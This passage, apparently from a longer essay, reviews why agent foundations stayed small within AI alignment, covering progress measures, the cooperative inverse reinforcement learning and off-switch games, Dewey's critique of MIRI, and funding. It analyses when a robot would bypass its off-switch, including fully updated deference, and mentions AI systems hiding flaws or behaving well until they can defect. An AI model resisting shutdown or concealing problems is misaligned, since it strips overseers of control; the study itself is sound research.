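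He thinks alignment suffers badly from having no such measure. Junior researchers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and a few leading figures end up directing everyone else. A typical project gets its only feedback after publication, when the author sees how well people receive the paper.

Richard Ngo, who had judged the shutdown contest, disagreed strongly. He argued that great science comes from new ways of describing the world, which can't be compared with the old ways on a single scale. He considers bad measures worse than none because they mislead people. He also thought it "extremely appropriate" for junior researchers to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing and making them more confident would make their research worse. In his view, good researchers can tell for themselves whether their work is good, and anyone who can't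 should make learning to do so their main task.

Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but said the particular measure he was proposing could be a good one. He also suggested a more general check, which is to use an insight to solve a problem nobody else can solve.

His measure has limits. At the time there was only one high-quality model for testing open-ended audits, and building it had taken 8 to 12 person-months. One reader added that an auditor could find every planted problem and still miss a natural one, especially if the system was trying to hide it.

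Ngo's advice is harder to follow without a mentor. He says junior researchers should follow the ideas they believe in or the ones they can get the best mentoring for. Not everyone can get mentoring, and a beginner who follows their own beliefs is relying on the judgement that most needs correcting. One commenter replied to Ngo along roughly these lines, arguing that if only a few experts can verify a piece of alignment research, everyone else has to take their word for it, so making research easier to check would give newcomers more independence. Ngo is right that a poor measure can mislead a whole field, but that is a good reason for a beginner to use several imperfect checks instead of one.

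### What the historical cases show

Both sides cite the history of science, but their examples also give some support to the other side. Altair's reader pointed out that Einstein was puzzling over light at 16 and had nothing ready to publish for about ten years. He did few experiments and shared his thoughts with few people. But experiments had already confirmed the theory of electricity and magnetism he was working on, so he knew what any replacement had to explain.

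His later theory of gravity had an even sharper test. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an early version of the theory and got 18. He kept working on that version for two more years. In November 1915 he repeated the calculation with the final version and got 43. He needed good judgement to carry on after a wrong answer, but he also had a known number to check against, and each check required only a calculation.

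Ngo used Darwin to argue that nobody can say in advance which problems a great theory will solve. When Darwin set out on his voyage in 1831, he didn't expect to explain how species change, so a measure of progress drawn up that year would have been useless to him. But he came to believe in evolution largely after specialists examined his specimens. In 1837 the ornithologist John Gould told him that mockingbirds from different Galápagos islands belonged to different species. Darwin got this feedback on a question he hadn't set out to answer because he had collected the birds and could show them to an expert.

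Kepler, whom the anonymous critic mentions, is a better example of the danger of attractive mathematics. In 1596 he proposed that the distances between the planets come from fitting the five regular solids, such as the cube, one inside another. The idea is beautiful but false, and he never abandoned it. He did give up circular orbits and discover the ellipse, because Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars were precise enough to show that his best theory was off by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full moon.

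Landauer's limit may be the closest of aysja's cases to agent foundations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, and experimenters did not confirm this directly until 2012. Physicists had good reason to take the argument seriously before then because it relied on thermodynamics, which had been tested for a century. Researchers in agent foundations can similarly rely on probability and computability theory, but they have no well-tested theory of agents to build on.

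Marks uses the example of atomic physics. Physicists proved in 1945 that they understood something by producing a far larger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have believed possible. They also had checks along the way, including a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. An alignment theorist has a harder task, because an AI system that behaves well may be safe or may only be waiting for a chance to behave badly.

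Most of these stories are about people who succeeded, so they can't show how often equally confident researchers without data were wrong. But they suggest that researchers judge best when they regularly check their ideas against something they don't control, such as an old observation, an established theory or a bird specialist's knowledge. A newcomer can look for such checks without running a laboratory.

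Research could also succeed too late. Benson-Tilsen compares alignment to trying to reach the Moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most agent foundations researchers are mathematicians whose work would eventually lead to calculus. Calculus would be very useful for getting to the Moon, but they would take an extremely long time to develop it.

Altair has looked for a closer precedent himself. He and Elizabeth, discussing how fields come to agree on their methods, considered studying chaos theory, which he thinks resembles agent foundations in being more like mathematics than science. Chaos theory had the advantage of easy computer experiments. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation from 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the simulated weather soon became completely different. He hadn't been looking for this effect, and he spent the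 next two years working out a simple set of equations that behaved the same way. Altair's rolling ball and leaking bottle are also simple enough for a beginner to simulate.

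## Whether unclear problems kept researchers away

Unclear problems and slow feedback would put off many beginners, which may explain why few outsiders joined agent foundations. But outsiders may also have understood the problems well enough and thought them unimportant, or funders may have paid for too few jobs.

### How many people work on it

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Eight of them worked at agent foundations organisations: five at Altair's group Dovetail, two at Kosoy's group CORAL, and one at Orthogonal. Organisations working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, had about 120. The agent foundations count would have been ten higher if MIRI's team had not left the year before.

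These are rough guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and they cover only organisations. They leave out the former MIRI researchers who carried on independently and most people who study agency at universities. Dovetail's size is also uncertain, since a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* puts Altair's group at an average of two full-time people that year. Even if the true total were five times as high, agent foundations would make up only about 6 per cent of technical AI safety.

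### One agenda, two receptions

Soares and Fallenstein wrote about all the topics in the 2014 agenda in the same style. Few outsiders took up highly reliable agent design, but university researchers did take up value learning (how a machine could learn what people want) and error tolerance (which includes corrigibility). In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy points to papers on both topics from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell had founded at Berkeley in 2016. If MIRI's writing style or its distance from universities had been the main obstacle, it should have kept researchers away from these topics too.

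They weren't the more clearly stated topics, either. A logician could have started on Logical Priors more easily than on Corrigibility. But it takes a long argument to connect the probabilities of logical sentences with safe AI, while it's easy to see why a machine should accept correction.

Value learning also suited methods that university researchers already had. Russell and Andrew Ng had published algorithms in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, or working out someone's goals from their behaviour. A student who wanted to study value learning could therefore find a supervisor who knew the subject.

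### Value learning as a game

In June 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student at Berkeley, published "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan. They treat value learning as a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff. Only the human knows what the payoff depends on, so the robot must learn it by watching her. The model specifies the possible states of the world, each player's actions, the effects of those actions and the robot's starting beliefs. A solution is the pair of strategies with the highest expected payoff.

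In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to the human, and the robot considers every way of dividing the dollar equally likely. The human actually values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

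If the human only considers her own turn, she makes two staples, which are worth two cents more than one of each. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, puts their value at 75 cents on average, and makes 90 of them. Together they make 92 staples, worth $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is worth $51. The human therefore does better by teaching the robot than by doing what would be best if she were alone, which is what standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do. A student could then ask what happens with more products, more turns or a human who sometimes makes mistakes.

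### The off-switch game

Later that year, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a similar game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. They describe their model as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. If $U$ is the value of the action to the human, both players get these payoffs:

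| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human allows the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |

Suppose the robot assigns a 75 per cent probability that the action will gain 4 points and a 25 per cent probability that it will lose 8. If it acts at once, its expected score is $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 8 = 1$ point. If it switches itself off, it scores nothing. If it waits, and the human presses the switch only when the action would be harmful, its expected score is $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ points. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth 2 points more, on average, than acting at once.

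Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general formula for this gain when the human is rational:

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\, P(U>0)\,E[U \mid U>0], \;\; P(U<0)\,E[-U \mid U<0] \,\big\}$$

In the example, the two quantities in the brackets are 3 and 2, so the gain is 2. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might also do harm.

This works because the robot learns something about the action from the human's decision. If the switch instead stopped the robot half the time, whether the action was good or bad, the robot would expect only half a point from waiting and would act at once. Soares and colleagues could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off, whereas in the new game the robot has a reason to keep the switch.

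That reason gets weaker if the human makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever the action is like, the robot expects this from waiting:

$$3(1-e) - 2e = 3 - 5e$$

The robot does better to wait than to act at once as long as the human's error rate, $e$, is below 40 per cent. But if it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, it acts without waiting for her once $e$ goes above about 10 per cent. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off.

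Other researchers could continue the work by changing its assumptions. The original analysis of human mistakes assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human errs according to a particular formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. That paper grew out of a MIRIx group's workshop, so people close to MIRI also benefited from Berkeley's version. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extended the model to players who can't see the whole situation.

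But the game is clear partly because it leaves out a difficult case, in which the designers have given the system the wrong goal. Soares and colleagues were looking for a safeguard that would still work in that case, while the game assumes that the robot already wants whatever the human wants. The robot's reason to wait also disappears as it learns. Once it is certain that the action is worth 4 points, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a tiny chance of human error makes it act at once. An Arbital article calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The 2024 paper cites that article, so academics and MIRI's side could at least argue about the same model.

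### Two plans for machine learning

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The following month MIRI published its own plan for research on learning systems, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch.

The two documents share some problems, such as how to keep a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its goal. "Concrete Problems" describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can finish sooner that way. It then suggests giving an agent a simple task, such as moving a block, in a simulated room full of vases, and seeing whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. MIRI's plan focuses more on what a good measure of a system's impact would have to do.

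"Concrete Problems" became one of the most cited papers in AI safety, and four of DeepMind's eight gridworlds test problems from it. MIRI dropped its plan in 2017. The experiments probably account for some of the difference, since a student could try the vase test without asking anyone what would count as success.

But MIRI's plan seems to have ended for internal reasons, not because outsiders ignored it. According to Issawiki, MIRI cancelled it when Taylor and LaVictoire left. Taylor had announced in 2016 that half the research team would spend most of their time on it for at least a year, so losing two people hurt it badly. MIRI was also moving its main effort to the new engineering-heavy research that year. The other document had authors at several large institutions, which had many more people to continue the work. Research on side effects also continued without MIRI's plan. Alexander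 Turner, who had won money in the AI Alignment Prize, later developed a measure of impact and tested it in the gridworlds.

"Concrete Problems" had six authors, and four of them, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, also had influence over funding as the technical advisors when Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI in 2016. The paper's success and their doubts about MIRI's research are therefore not independent signs of what the wider field thought.

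### Dewey's argument from lack of interest

In his 2017 essay, Dewey gives a 10 per cent chance that highly reliable agent design, if researchers developed it to a high level, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

He starts with an estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that such theories will apply to advanced AI systems. He looked for cases of someone using a complete theory of ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and found none. Solomonoff's theory and AIXI had been available for years, and he thought some theories like these should already be helping with existing systems if they were going to help with advanced AI. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

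His second reason for doubt was the lack of support among AI researchers. Taking this into account, he put the estimate at about 20 per cent, assuming little other alignment research took place. Finally, he thought it about 75 per cent likely that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If those approaches worked, MIRI's theories would have little left to contribute, so he lowered his estimate to 10 per cent.

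Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual papers explained some of the lack of interest. But he expected a reasonable number of AI researchers to recognise good basic science even when its style was unfamiliar. Open Philanthropy's reviewers generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar impressed some of them. Dewey thought that if the reviewers had just misunderstood MIRI or disliked its style, their reviews would have been less accurate and more uniformly dismissive. Support for MIRI's other topics also made him doubt that poor communication was the main problem.

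He made an exception for decision theory. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work was a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, mostly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it had told him so. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the fact that few professional philosophers championed it. He didn't excuse AI researchers' lack of interest in the rest of MIRI's research in the same way, because he knew of no similar endorsements from people who had studied it.

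A few months later, Open Philanthropy raised MIRI's grant, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher admired logical induction. This was only one reviewer, but by Dewey's reasoning, that researcher's praise should have made the silence of other AI researchers slightly weaker evidence.

Dewey still wanted some of the research to continue, because few others would do it and he thought a 10 per cent chance of helping was worth funding. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this, but he was less enthusiastic about expanding it than about funding other work, partly because highly reliable agent design had attracted few AI researchers and so would do less to build the field. This lack of support can sustain itself, because a topic with few supporters receives less money, which leaves fewer people to work on it and win over others.

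### Replies to Dewey

Soares replied that he worried about design decisions that seem small when people make them. He compared them with the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Any system that reasons about the real world will be uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs, and Soares thought its designers needed to understand that kind of reasoning. He explained that MIRI studied logical uncertainty for this reason, not to prevent one particular disaster.

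Dewey asked for one or two examples of failures the research would address. In a further reply, someone on MIRI's side said that the problems should help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes", and that there usually wasn't a simple link between one problem and one failure. If Dewey still had to ask after his 100 hours on the agenda, most newcomers were unlikely to work out why a given problem mattered, however well they understood the mathematics.

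The public debate didn't clear this up. *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (2020), where HRAD stands for highly reliable agent design, tries to summarise the debate three years later and says "it's not even clear what the disagreement is about".

A reader of Dewey's essay suspected that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was much easier to criticise usefully, because he was already writing code and pseudocode. He thought Yudkowsky's proposal to work out what people would want if they knew more had avoided some objections because it was vague. The reader replied that people had criticised it for being vague. Both have a point, but a researcher can do less with a complaint about vagueness than with a specific error found in code.

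### Money and prestige

Richard Ngo gives a different explanation in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (Ngo, 2026). He thinks Open Philanthropy cared too much about prestige, and that Dewey deferred to the research taste of people who did not yet take the dangers of AI seriously. Around the time MIRI received its $500,000 in 2016, Russell received about ten times as much for CHAI. In 2017 MIRI got $3.75 million, while groups at universities got almost $10 million and OpenAI got $30 million. Ngo argues that this made MIRI a small niche in the field it had founded, and shaped what people thought alignment research was.

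The money must have affected how many people could make a living from each kind of research. But it doesn't explain why Berkeley researchers took up value learning, because they published their first paper on the cooperative game before CHAI opened. It also doesn't explain why agent foundations remained so small later, because MIRI didn't expand its Agent Foundations team as its grants grew. An outsider who wanted to join would have found few openings even with a generous funder.

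### Did outsiders understand and disagree?

Many AI researchers may have understood the problems but decided that they had little to do with neural networks. Open Philanthropy's advisors had shared this doubt in 2016. As deep learning succeeded, a student could reasonably prefer to study existing systems, even if MIRI had explained its theory perfectly.

Some of the comments on Ngo's retrospective support this explanation. One commenter thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for the kind of elegant theory that physicists have, so theorists will have to make badly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replies that people could have said the same about physics before Newton and about life before Darwin, although he accepts that some fields remain messy. An early contributor, whose proof underlies the result about cooperating FairBots, calls agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy"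 but doesn't see much connection between it and the AI systems now in development. This person proved one of the field's best-known theorems, so they can't have been put off by not understanding the field.

Researchers also leave for more ordinary reasons. A former MIRI research associate recalls joining in the hope of doing mathematics on decision theory, but finding less of the mathematics they liked than they had expected. They also received many emails about saving the world, which they found overwhelming on top of a job at Google, and they left the programme later that year.

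Ngo was fairly dismissive of agent foundations during his first five years in AI safety, when he worked in engineering, philosophy, forecasting and governance. He took it up about two years before writing the retrospective, despite lacking a strong background in mathematics. By his account, his view of which research mattered had changed. He had come to believe that alignment needed new scientific concepts and that no other part of the field was consistently trying to develop them. He admits that readers could see him as promoting his own work.

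In an earlier essay, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), Ngo argues that alignment and machine learning researchers also thought in different terms. Machine learning researchers expected people to specify an agent's goal with a reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language didn't fit. Alignment researchers could sometimes translate their ideas into machine learning terms before there was strong evidence for them, but the work was slow and unrewarding. Ideas such as situational awareness (an AI system's knowledge of its own circumstances) became more accepted because they described language models well. Ngo now thinks that he and others put too much effort into translation, which sometimes left them more confused.

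The off-switch game is a good counterexample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues restated an alignment problem in standard game theory, and other people took it up years before there was a language model to test. The restatement also left out part of the original problem, as Ngo would expect. Problems about logical uncertainty were already stated in standard logic, and most AI researchers still ignored them, so the lack of a standard formulation can't have been the only obstacle.

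Now that AI systems act as agents, some established researchers are returning to basic questions about agency. *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Conitzer, lists questions from a December 2025 alignment workshop, including what agency means and whether it is a good way to think about AI. The cryptographers at RESI plan to work out which safety guarantees are possible under explicit assumptions. Both groups start from established academic subjects, as the Berkeley researchers did.

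A beginner without a university post has fewer options. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) describes reading one mentor's page after another and applying for short research jobs in AI safety, so far mostly without success. Garg sees each project as a mentor's bet on what is worth studying. Since so few people work in agent foundations, few of these projects can be about it, and a newcomer who would have liked the subject may never see one.
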